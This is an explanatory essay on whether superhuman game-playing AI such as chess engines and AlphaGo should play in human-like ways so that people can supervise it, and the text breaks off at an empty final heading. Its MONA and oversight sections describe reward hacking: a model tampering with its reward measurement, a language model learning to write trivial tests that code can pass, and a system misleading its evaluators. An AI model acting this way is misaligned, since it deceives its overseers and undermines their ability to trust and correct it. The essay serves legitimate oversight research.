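# Should Superhuman Game-Playing AI Play Like a Human? Strength, Results and Human Supervision

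## How game programs came to play better than people and differently from them

Computer programs now play chess, Go and several other board games at a superhuman level, meaning they get better results than the best human players. They often win with moves that experts would not have chosen and sometimes cannot explain. Chess players call their programs "engines", and they call a strong move an "engine move" if they would expect only a computer to play it. This difference from human play may not matter to someone who only wants to win, but it may matter a good deal to a supervisor, a person who has to approve a program's moves, score them, correct them or take over mid-game. Researchers therefore disagree on whether a superhuman program should also make decisions the way people do.

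IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes the gap in skill at that time as still narrow, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates the definitive arrival of superhuman chess to 2005. Go, in which two players surround territory with stones, followed in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the eighteen-time world champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Infostart's *Az AI már megnyerte a sakkjátszmát* (2026) describes AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game as almost unimaginable until then. The World Computer Chess Championship was held for the last time in October 2024, and its organisers wrote of the top programs that "making them stronger has no real research value".

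### How a program chooses a move

No program can calculate chess to the end, because the possible continuations multiply with every move (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025, *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*). A program has to select which continuations to examine, and many modern programs do this with three components. The policy gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The value is an estimate of the likely result from a position. Search looks ahead through possible continuations and corrects both the probabilities and the value.

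Suppose White's queen on d1 can capture a black knight on d5, but a black pawn on e6 guards the knight. White considers three moves: taking the knight with the queen, pushing a pawn from c2 to c4 to attack the knight, and castling. A badly trained policy gives these moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (all numbers in this example are invented). The value after the capture is 0.75, on a scale where 1 is a certain win for White, because White has just won a knight. A program without search would take the knight and lose its queen to the pawn.

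Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) avoids this by making many short passes through the possible continuations. In the version that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, made famous, each pass follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value that earlier passes found for the move (0 if there were none), P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of passes so far, n is the number that went through this move, and c is a constant, here 1. At Black's turns, the search uses the same rule to look for the best move for Black. Each pass ends at a position the search has not reached before, and that position's value is included in the averages of the moves that led there.

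The first pass goes to the queen capture, which has the highest probability, and returns 0.75. The second also goes there, reaches Black's recapture and returns 0.05, which lowers the average to 0.40. A third pass lowers the average to 0.28. The capture now scores 0.28 + 0.22 = 0.50, while the pawn push, still unexamined, scores 0.3 × √3 = 0.52. The fourth pass therefore goes to the pawn push and returns 0.60, and most later passes go there too. The program plays the move with the most passes.

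Leela Chess Zero, an open-source implementation of AlphaZero, works this way. Stockfish, another leading engine, uses alpha-beta search, which abandons a line as soon as one reply makes it worse than an alternative already found. In the example, Stockfish can discard the queen capture once it finds the pawn's recapture, without examining Black's other replies. It scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Human experts once wrote the rules behind those scores, but Cerioli and colleagues note that recent versions use a neural network.

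Policy and value come from training. In imitation learning, developers take positions from recorded human games and adjust the network until it gives a high probability to the move the person played. If the data come from beginners who often take the knight, the policy will favour taking it. In self-play, the program plays against itself, and training moves the policy towards the moves that search favoured and the value towards the results of the games. The queen capture keeps losing, so its probability falls towards zero. The better policy strengthens the next round of search, which produces better games to train on.

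AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg observe that researchers have mostly used imitation learning for tasks in which people still outperform machines, but their own chess model, Maia, uses human games to predict the moves of players at a given skill level.

### What a rating measures

Players and programs alike carry an Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

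expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

According to Jacobs in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game*, Stockfish has a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the greatest human player. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/101, or about 0.01 per game. Carlsen could therefore expect about one point from a hundred games, for example from two draws and 98 losses. This estimate is rough because engines play mostly other engines and people play mostly other people, and ratings from different pools are not directly comparable.

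Elo ratings depend only on game results. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls according to how far the score differed from the expected score. Two players with equal ratings may still choose different moves in most positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg make the same point about decisions in general, that a person and a program with similar accuracy may make very different decisions.

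### What engines do differently

Cerioli and colleagues looked for differences of this sort in 2,400 chess games, 1,200 between grandmasters and 1,200 between Stockfish and Leela in official engine tournaments from 2019 to 2024. The journal APS Open Science published the study in 2026. Its subject is what chess players call tension, a state in which pieces could capture one another and neither side has yet done so. To measure it, the researchers draw a network after every half-move, or ply. The nodes are pieces and contested empty squares, and there are three kinds of link:

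- An attack link joins a piece to an enemy piece that it can capture.
- A defence link joins a piece to a friendly piece if it could recapture after an enemy took that piece.
- A control link joins a piece to an empty square if it could capture an enemy piece that moved there.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes share a link. The number of routes of n steps along the links grows roughly as λ₁ⁿ, so a high value means that one exchange can set off many others. In the position with the black knight, the queen's attack and the pawn's defence give a tension of √2 (about 1.41), counting only the links that meet at the knight. Pushing the pawn to c4 adds another attack and raises the tension to √3 (about 1.73). Capturing the knight on d5 removes all these links.

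Tension follows a similar curve in human and engine games. It climbs for about 30 plies, stays high until about ply 60 and then falls as pieces leave the board. Grandmasters follow memorised openings up to about ply 40. Once they have to calculate for themselves, they trade pieces and simplify the position, whereas engines keep it complex for longer and with more pieces on the board. Captures make up 20.2% of the moves in the grandmasters' games and 13.0% in the engines' games. The paper is inconsistent about whether tension peaks higher in the grandmasters' games (main text) or the engines' (an appendix), so its finding about how long tension lasts is more reliable.

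This difference may only reflect the engines' greater strength. Total tension over a game rises almost linearly with Elo rating among people, and it also rises with Stockfish's search depth, so engines might simply continue the human trend. Time may contribute too. The engines had about 120 minutes each, while the paper labels the grandmasters' games as rapid or blitz, which are shorter formats. Grandmasters with long time limits sustain slightly more tension, though the curve keeps much the same shape. Cerioli and colleagues concede that their measure does not clearly separate stronger play from artificial play. High tension is also not a sign of skill in itself, since games of random moves produced more of it than either the grandmasters or the engines.

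Two further results point to a difference in kind. When the researchers limited Stockfish to searching between one and five plies ahead, it still sustained more tension than people of the same estimated rating, although they call those ratings coarse approximations. The peaks rise with rating among people but fall slightly as Stockfish searches deeper, which greater strength alone would not obviously produce. 川勝 (2026), in *AIがチェスで圧勝する理由の一端が見えてきた*, quotes the researchers as saying that people and AI differ in how they handle complexity and not only in strength. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, chess players have long had a similar impression of weakened engines, which are easier to beat but do not necessarily seem more human.

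Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people simplify positions because their memory and attention are limited, and that this may let them keep calculating accurately. If so, a supervisor who takes over from an engine will often inherit the kind of position that people try to avoid. A lead may also be worth less than it looks. Players at least one pawn ahead at ply 40, by Stockfish's evaluation, won about 71% of the time in human games and about 59% in engine games. These findings concern chess, but Cerioli's *AI versus humans in complex games* extends the measure to Go, where tension comes from vulnerable groups of stones and unsettled territory.

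### Three meanings of "human-like"

A program can resemble people in its moves, in its reasons for them, or in how easily people understand it, and each kind of resemblance can occur without the others.

In its plainest sense, "human-like play" means that a program chooses the same moves as people of a stated skill would choose in the same positions. The term is best kept for this meaning, because anyone with a record of human games can test it. Matching moves are little evidence of matching reasons, even among human players. Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with engines. Jacobs reports that the German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical copying of an engine's top choice "hitting spacebar". A player who does this looks strong until the opponent deviates, and may then lose without understanding why.

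A program might instead share human concepts or reasons, such as the safety of the king or the weakness of a pawn. It could still choose different moves, because it calculates further. Asimov Press raises the opposite possibility for scientific AI, that its knowledge may consist of concepts that do not correspond to human ones.

Finally, a move may be one that people can understand, whether a person or a program found it. In the example above, the search chose the pawn push by averaging numbers over many passes, which is not how a person thinks, but a club player would still see the point of the move at once. People can also play moves that baffle other people. In a game he won at the 2024 Candidates Tournament, the Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered a standard opening with a move that engines had long rated as flawed. Peter Leko, a former challenger for the world title,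 said that he had not seen it in 25 years and was "speechless".

### Why superhuman play requires departures

A superhuman program cannot choose the same move as the best human player in every position. If it did, it would get the same results and rating as that player. To get better results, it must choose differently in some positions, and at least some of those choices must be improvements.

This argument does not establish how many of a program's moves must differ from a human's, since one better move at a critical moment can decide a game in which a grandmaster would have played all the others. Nor does it show that a program must play moves that no person would. The best human player gets tired, runs short of time and overlooks things, so a program that always played as that player does on a good day would score better than the player does. A program that picked the strongest of the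 moves proposed by several grandmasters probably would too. Both programs would depart from what one particular person would have done, but every move would be one that people recognise. How strong such a program could become would have to be tested by experiment.

The dispute is thus over how much and in what ways a program should be allowed to depart from human play, since restricting it to human moves may weaken it, while allowing other moves may leave its supervisor unable to judge it. Supporters of human-like play argue that people can supervise a program properly only if its decisions resemble those people would make. Those who judge by results reply that a good enough record is sufficient evidence, whatever the moves look like. Others ask only for play that a weaker partner can follow and continue, even if no human would have chosen the same moves.

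## The case for human-like play when people supervise

Supporters of human-like play expect people to stay involved after programs have overtaken them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg accept that people will probably give up some tasks, such as solving large systems of equations, but they see three reasons why people will remain involved in others. The transition may be long, so that people and programs work together for years. Regulations may require a person to oversee important decisions. People may also carry on because they enjoy the activity, as chess players do. Programs could assist and teach these people, but the programs' methods differ so much from human ones that they may be "uninterpretable, hard to learn from, or even dangerous for humans to follow".

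A chess engine might recommend giving up a rook because it has found an attack that wins in nine precise moves. A player who makes the sacrifice but misses the fourth move has lost a rook for nothing and would have done better with a safer move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia as a first step towards narrowing the gap between human and machine methods.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, connect human-like play to supervision more directly. They object that leading engines make moves that even experts cannot understand and do not adjust to their opponent's strength. Their program, Allie, learned from human games which moves people choose, how long they think and when they resign. They want such a program to be skill-calibrated, winning about half its games against opponents of any strength while still playing like a person. They suggest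 that this could be valuable where superhuman systems have to be "overseen by imperfect human partners".

If Allie wins half its games against a club player, it is playing at club strength, so the club player has no superhuman system to oversee. Skill calibration would have to take another form to help a supervisor. For instance, a strong program might choose from several winning moves the one that a person of the supervisor's strength would be most likely to consider.

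A gap in ability appears to make supervision harder. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often weaker AI systems succeed in supervising stronger ones. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a task about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. But the overseers were AI systems, and the estimates are based on the players' ability, not on how familiar their behaviour looked. Seeing familiar moves does not make a supervisor a stronger player, so these figures are a reason to worry about the gap but not evidence that human-like play would close it.

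Both chess papers cite supervision as a motivation, but neither tests whether human-like play improves supervision. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how well Maia predicts people's moves and how well another network predicts their blunders. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely Allie matched people's moves, thinking times and resignations, whether its games against them were even, and what its opponents thought of it. Their immediate aim was a realistic sparring partner, and they left the oversight of superhuman systems to future work. In *Maia-2*, a later paper from the Maia group, Tang, Jiao and colleagues instead cite teaching through "more relatable AI partners" as their motivation.

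### The argument step by step

Neither chess paper sets out the argument from supervision in full. It needs four premises:

1. People will supervise some programs that play better than they do.
2. To do so, they will have to judge individual moves, because results come too late or do not show everything that matters.
3. People judge moves better when the moves resemble those that people make. (This needs evidence.)
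4. When a human-like program goes wrong, its faulty moves still look wrong. (This needs evidence.)

If all four hold, human-like play improves supervision, which is a reason to want it even if it makes a program somewhat weaker. People who judge programs by results would reject the claim that supervisors must look at individual moves, since anyone can count wins. The two premises that need evidence are about what people notice and how well they judge it. Neither a program's rating nor its move-matching accuracy (the share of positions in which its first choice is the move the human played) can settle either premise.

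The closest recent statement of this argument is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about AI in general. It cites AlphaGo as evidence that a program which learns from rewards will not keep to strategies that human experts can understand. Researchers can try to help overseers understand more strategies by giving them better tools, but this may never cover everything the program learns. *MONA* proposes instead to keep the program to strategies that experts can understand.

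A related dispute concerns an AI's motives rather than its behaviour. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, asked how human-like the motives of a safe AI need to be. He doubts that alien motives are enough to predict disaster. He argues that they imply odd behaviour on some inputs, but that these need not be the inputs that matter, and the behaviour need not be catastrophic. Human-like moves would not settle this dispute, because a program can match people's moves without sharing their reasons.

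### Approving moves and noticing malfunctions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a safety layer deliberately set up to make harms rarer and less severe. In a game, the supervisor may have to approve moves, notice malfunctions, score moves for training or take over. Human-like play would help with each of these tasks in a different way.

A supervisor who approves a move before anyone knows its result can judge it only by their own understanding. Farquhar and colleagues recall that AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol at first looked like a blunder to top players, and that no human overseer could have predicted how much it would help. A supervisor with a veto would probably have blocked it. A human-like program would mostly play moves the supervisor had already considered, so the supervisor could concentrate on the others.

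But if supervisors approved only the moves they would have played themselves, the program's extra strength would be wasted. That strength is useful when the program finds a move that a supervisor would have missed but can recognise as sound, as a weaker player might recognise the pawn push in the earlier example. Supervisors might also approve moves too readily. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists over-reliance among the known effects of automation when people make the final decision. Familiar-looking moves could make this worse by giving supervisors less reason to stop and check.

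To notice a malfunction, a supervisor needs a sense of what normal play looks like. In a commentary on AlphaGo's games against Lee, the Future of Life Institute pointed out that the program sought the most certain win and ignored the margin, so half a point was enough. Lee's chances may have been shrinking steadily while human experts thought the board looked even. An observer judging by the size of the lead could not have told whether the program was in full control of the game or losing control. A supervisor of a human-like program could judge its play by standards from their own games.

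A calculation shows how much this might matter (the numbers are illustrative and come from no study). Suppose that 1% of a program's moves are faulty and that faulty moves look strange to the supervisor 80% of the time. If the program plays like a person, sound moves look strange only 5% of the time. The probability that a strange move is faulty is then

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0080 / 0.0575 ≈ 14%

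If the program often plays in unfamiliar ways, sound moves might look strange 40% of the time. The probability falls to

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.40) = 0.0080 / 0.4040 ≈ 2%

Faults are equally common and visible in both cases, and only the number of false alarms differs. False alarms use up a supervisor's limited time. The table assumes that the supervisor can examine 50 strange moves per 1,000 moves played, and that an examination always reveals a fault if there is one. The last row describes a human-like program whose faults look strange only 10% of the time.

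| Program | Faulty moves that look strange | Sound moves that look strange | Strange moves per 1,000 | Probability that a strange move is faulty | Faults found in 50 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 80% | 5% | about 58 | 14% | about 7 |
| Unfamiliar | 80% | 40% | 404 | 2% | about 1 |
| Human-like, with faults that blend in | 10% | 5% | about 51 | 2% | about 1 |

If the human-like program's faults also look familiar, its supervisor does no better than the supervisor of the unfamiliar program. More time wouldn't help much, because nine of the human-like program's ten faults in every 1,000 moves don't look strange. The supervisor of the unfamiliar program could find eight of its ten faults by examining all 404 strange moves. So for this task, human-like play helps only if it makes sound moves look more familiar without doing the same for faulty ones.

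The difference between the first two programs grows when a malfunction lasts for several moves. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the program has broken down, that a breakdown makes each move look strange 80% of the time, and that the moves are otherwise independent. Each strange move multiplies the odds of a breakdown by 80/5 = 16 for the human-like program and by 80/40 = 2 for the unfamiliar one. After two strange moves in a row, the probability of a breakdown is about 72% for the human-like program and 4% for the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar program's supervisor would have to see seven strange moves in a row before a breakdown became more likely than not.

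### Scoring moves for training

A supervisor may also score candidate moves so that training can favour the better ones. A wrong score does more damage here than a single wrong approval, because the program learns from it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies mistakes caused by haste or inattention as a tractable problem, and people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks well as a fundamental one. It predicts that this inability will matter especially with superhuman systems, because people's errors in judging them are very hard to model. If experts had scored AlphaGo's 37th move when they first saw it, training on their scores would have discouraged the move.

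Supporters of human-like play would keep the candidates within the range that people can score accurately. Farquhar and colleagues worked out a method of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to take the actions that earn the most reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it as well as for its own:

credit = immediate reward + expected later rewards

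Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

credit = immediate reward + overseer's approval

In MONA, the overseer estimates how useful an action will be later, without seeing how it turned out. In chess, ordinary training would reward a sacrifice that leads to a win twenty moves later, whether or not anyone understood why. MONA would reward the sacrifice only if the overseer understood its purpose when it was played.

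This protects against reward hacking, where a program earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. For example, a program might spend several steps tampering with the measurement that its later rewards depend on. MONA gives it no credit for those later rewards, so it has no incentive to prepare the tampering, even if the overseer would never detect it. MONA does not protect against a single action that misleads the overseer.

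The drawback is that the program will not learn very good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and in early 2025 they advised against using MONA on existing systems because the risks it guards against were still limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for systems that run scientific experiments. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results restores the incentive to make false discoveries, while one who checks only whether the experiment followed its registered plan may be too strict for the system to discover anything.

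MONA only partly supports the case for human-like play. It requires moves whose point people can see, but an overseer can approve a move that no person would have chosen. Farquhar and colleagues also treat Go as an exception. They write that AlphaGo's strange move was very good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified, since winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a real discovery or an error that the reward fails to penalise, and people cannot reliably tell which. On this reasoning, a program whose only purpose is to win at Go has little need for MONA.

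### Taking over

*Keeping an Eye on AI* uses the word "handover" for when a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limits of its competence. In a game, that person has to continue from whatever position the program has created. A human-like program would tend to leave the kind of position people reach in their own games, rather than the tense positions that engines sustain.

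The supervisor also has to be ready to take over. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* mentions reduced awareness of the situation and loss of skill as further effects of automation, and both would hurt someone who has only been watching. Familiar moves might make the game easier to follow, but they would not replace practice. A model of human error could also help, by steering the program away from positions where a person of the supervisor's rating is likely to blunder. But the program could use such a model without playing like a person, so the need to take over is a weaker argument for human-like moves than the need to notice malfunctions.

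### Do people judge familiar moves better?

In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, said that people may have a harder time judging things that "move far away from what they would do". He said this could happen gradually, as the program's first steps look a little odd but not terrible, and it later reaches situations that people do not understand at all. They may then trust the numerical reward more and their own understanding less. This account is plausible, but Lindner offered it as an intuition.

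Familiarity can also come from experience with a program. A supervisor who has studied thousands of Stockfish games may find its moves normal, though few people would choose them. In the example above, this would lower the 40% rate of false alarms without any change to the program. Explanations of the program's moves might have a similar effect. A contributor to the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* says that strategies no human would think of "should ideally be explainable", at least in principle. A fair test of human-like play would therefore compare it with an engine whose supervisors have had time to get used to it or receive explanations of its moves.

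It would also have to measure supervisors' accuracy separately from their comfort. Supervisors might approve familiar moves faster and more confidently while letting through just as many bad ones. If human-like play really helped, they would approve more sound moves and reject more faulty ones.

### Do faults remain visible?

Lindner's case for MONA depends on bad plans looking bad early on. He told Filan that a program's preparation for tampering with its reward "looks really weird to humans". An overseer doesn't need to work out the scheme, only to score the strange step lower than a normal one.

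In one of the MONA experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For example, a test might check only that an empty list gives zero, so code that always returned zero would pass. Under MONA, the model scored lower on the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back.

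Filan doubted that this would carry over to other cases, because a trivial test can be correct, and an overseer who scored only correctness would have no reason to mark it down. Lindner agreed that the scoring had probably made the difference. Another language model did the scoring, and although its instructions mentioned only correctness, it seems to have scored thorough tests higher too. Lindner considers this a reasonable imitation of a human overseer, who would also notice that something was wrong. But the fault was visible because the model happened to favor thorough tests, and no person took part in the scoring.

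Another difficulty is that chess programs trained on human games learn human mistakes too. One of Allie's opponents praised it for making "human mistakes" and compared it favourably with a weakened Stockfish that makes absurd ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia predicts even people's large blunders better than versions of Leela do. Human mistakes are desirable in a sparring partner, but they may be the worst kind for a supervisor, since the mistakes people make most often are presumably the ones they find hardest to see. A software error that produced random moves, however, would stand out more clearly against human-like play than against an engine's. The premise that faults stay visible is therefore plausible for faults unrelated to the human games, but doubtful for errors the program copied from them.

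Training can also hide a program's faults when its reward depends on the supervisor's approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it a fundamental problem that people can be misled and their evaluations gamed. Filan gave Lindner an example, which he attributed to Richard Ngo, of an AI that writes a book while a person scores each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. The person may approve of the opening because they expect the book to sell, and not notice that it is turning into propaganda. A chess program rewarded for looking human to its supervisor would likewise be rewarded for making its bad moves look human.

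## The case that good results are enough

Result-based evaluation judges a program by its outcomes, such as its share of wins. One attraction of this approach is that a program rewarded only for winning has no incentive to make its bad moves look human. Supporters argue that a game defines success exactly, so a program that wins needs no further justification. They also argue that requiring human-like moves would introduce human errors that the program could otherwise avoid.

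### What the rules of a game settle

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and luck plays no part. Each position therefore has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. A move is correct if it preserves the best result the player can still force and a mistake if it doesn't, whatever people think of it.

Suppose someone requires the program to play human-like moves. A strong enough program would find a correct move anyway when the human move is correct, and the requirement makes it play worse when the human move is a mistake. The requirement can change the program's move without harm only when several moves are equally correct, because the program can then pick the most human one.

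But nobody can calculate perfect play for most positions. People and programs both have to estimate, so human judgement might still be useful evidence about which moves are correct. Supporters of result-based evaluation reply that wins are better evidence, if there are enough of them. Each of two equally strong Go players has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, so AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was fairly weak evidence by itself that it was the stronger player. Winning at least 60 games out of 100 would be more convincing, since an equal player would do so less than 3% of the time.

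Go players also turned out to be wrong about some things they had been confident of. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) cites a saying that the fourth line from the edge brings influence, the third brings territory and the second brings only defeat. In one game AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line for just four points of territory. Most players would have rejected the idea at once, but the stones kept White's groups apart and AlphaGo went on to gain a winning advantage. AlphaGo also invaded corners early in the game, which textbooks had long discouraged, and left out some of the exchanges that usually follow.

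By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the early corner invasion in an official game, and the Korean professional Kim Jiseok had won with another of AlphaGo's variations. DeepMind picked these examples to show its program at its best, so they can't be used to judge how often AlphaGo's odd moves were good. But they show that what counts as "human-like" depends on when the games were played. A program restricted to moves that humans were playing in 2015 would have missed some that professionals were playing two years later.

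### Move 37

The best-known case is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Lee had a white stone on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge. Spokane Public Radio's *Google A.I. Computer Takes Second Game From Human Champion* (2016) says little seemed to be happening there. AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone diagonally next to Lee's, on the fifth line.

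Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gains territory there while the attacker gains influence over the centre. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, where the opponent gets only a narrow strip. Against a stone on the fourth line the strip is wider, and conventional teaching considered that too much to give away.

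Michael Redmond, a leading professional commentating in English, said he did not know whether the move was good or bad and called it "a very strange move". His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. According to the Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*, Lee stared at the board, left the room for a few minutes and then took almost 16 minutes to reply.

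Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in October 2015, told Google Arts & Culture that this figure came from AlphaGo's calculations. The program could make this estimate because its training began with imitation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* explains that the system first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. It could therefore prefer a move that it rated as very unlikely for a human.

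The figure is a model's prediction, not a count from real games. Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 for Lee's 78th move, which helped him win the fourth game. A low probability therefore shows that a move is unusual, but not that only a machine could find it.

Lee resigned the second game after 211 moves and said he had never felt he was leading. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AlphaGo's estimates had pointed to a win from about the midway point. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) adds that the professional commentators could not tell then who was ahead. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis calls Move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

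That may give the move too much credit. AlphaGo's win shows that it played better over 211 moves, but not which moves won the game. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, would make one other exchange first and then play the same move. But its estimate of who is winning hardly changes after the move, and other moves were about as good. Move 37 is strong evidence that experts can mistake a sound move for a blunder, but weaker evidence that AlphaGo needed such a move to win.

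### What a veto would have done

A supervisor who had to approve Move 37 on sight would have had little to judge it by except reactions like Redmond's and Garlock's. After a veto, AlphaGo would have played its next choice, and if KataGo's evaluation is correct, that single veto might have hurt AlphaGo's chances of winning very little. Regularly blocking strange moves would have hurt them more.

Commentators criticised AlphaGo for giving away points late in the second game. AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, so Irpan, an AI researcher who wrote notes after each game, thought these moves made the win safer. A supervisor who judged moves by points would have vetoed them.

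Whether a veto pays depends on how many strange moves are faulty and what the faults cost. Suppose that replacing a faulty move raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and replacing a sound one lowers it by 2 (invented numbers). If a share f of the strange moves is faulty, the average gain from a veto is

10 × f − 2 × (1 − f)

This is positive only if f is above 1/6, or about 17%. In the earlier illustration of malfunctions, a strange move was faulty 14% of the time for the human-like program and 2% of the time for the unfamiliar one. A supervisor of either program would do better not to interfere, because vetoing every strange move would lower the chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points per veto for the human-like program and 1.8 for the unfamiliar one.

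The fourth game is a harder case for this position. AlphaGo had a strong lead when Lee played his 78th move, and its reply was a mistake. A veto would probably not have stopped that reply, because the mistake was not obvious and some professional commentators were considering the same move. AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances did not fall until around move 87. It then played a series of poor moves, including one that Irpan could see was awful even though he had played only about ten games of Go in his life.

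Irpan's best guess is that the search chose moves as if its opponent were another AlphaGo. Once every safe continuation looked lost, the search favoured gambles that would work only if the opponent blundered. A person would have known that Lee would not make such simple errors.

A supervisor could have vetoed these later moves, though perhaps too late to save the game. But a journalist said at the press conference that experts had hesitated to question them because they were not sure the moves were mistakes. AlphaGo had won the first three games, partly with moves that had looked wrong, and this record made people less willing to trust their own judgement, which this time was correct.

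The experts were unsure about other moves as well. In the fifth game, Redmond thought that AlphaGo's 48th move looked like the error in the fourth. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, allowed that an early move of this kind might have been a creative new idea, while Irpan describes AlphaGo as missing a known tactic early on and coming from behind to win. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond called Lee's winning move in the fourth game brilliant but became convinced a day later that it did not work. If leading professionals both overrate and underrate single moves, a veto based on their first impressions would be a poor safeguard. AlphaGo's results gave no warning of its fourth-game error either, since it had won every earlier game against Lee.

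### Training with and without human games

DeepMind later tested what human examples contribute to a Go program. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only through self-play. For comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of expert games. Both networks then used search when they played.

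The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves. It also played better at first, but the self-trained network overtook it within 24 hours of training and became much stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

The comparison between the two networks is more informative than the 100–0 score because AlphaGo Zero differed from the older program in both design and training data. The two networks shared a design, and the one that predicted human moves better played worse. Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard patterns of human play and found unfamiliar ones. This supports the claim that a program can learn whatever is good in human play from the results of its own games.

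Human-likeness may not be what held the other network back. That network had no chance to learn from the consequences of its moves, whereas self-play kept supplying new games at a rising standard. A program could also learn from both human games and results, as the original AlphaGo did. The experiment shows that predicting human moves is a different skill from winning, and that training for prediction is a poor way to reach the highest level of play.

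### Similarity as a sign of competence

Cheung (2026) turns this into a general argument in *Beneficial Misalignment*, an essay on the blog of the Poggio lab at MIT. The essay mainly criticizes a habit in NeuroAI, a field that combines neuroscience and AI. Researchers there often measure progress by how closely an artificial network's internal representations resemble those of a brain. "Alignment" in the essay means this similarity, not whether a system pursues the goals people want it to.

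Cheung accepts that similarity to humans is a useful sign of competence up to human level. A robot that walks like a person, for example, is probably walking well. Beyond that level, similarity is no longer a useful sign, because a system that must process information exactly as people do cannot use methods that people lack. He offers Move 37 as his main example and concludes that we should judge a system by whether it achieves goals such as inventions, cures and discoveries.

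Matching a master's moves stops being a reliable sign of progress once a program reaches the master's level. Suppose that each position has one best move and that a master finds it 60% of the time. A program that copies the master perfectly also finds the best move 60% of the time. A program that always finds the best move matches the master only in the 60% of positions where the master was right. To get from the first program to the second, developers would have to accept a fall in move-matching accuracy from 100% to 60%. Below the master's level, improvement and imitation can go together, since a beginner who learns to choose the master's moves is mostly getting better.

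A program can play like a human even when it is stronger than its human opponent, so its style can be a poor guide to its strength. AlphaGo beat Fan 5–0, but Toby Manning, who refereed the match, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that he could not tell from the moves which player was the computer. Hassabis described the program's style at the time as quite human-like.

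Cheung's claim that human-like processing caps a system at human level is too strong, at least for games, because a tireless program could outperform people using their own methods. His example is also about a move, while his argument is mostly about internal representations, and either can be human-like without the other. He makes an exception for people who want to understand the brain, who may find a brain-like model worth having even if it is less capable. Someone who needs to supervise a program could ask for a similar exception, since they also want something besides the best result.

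### How a current benchmark scores results

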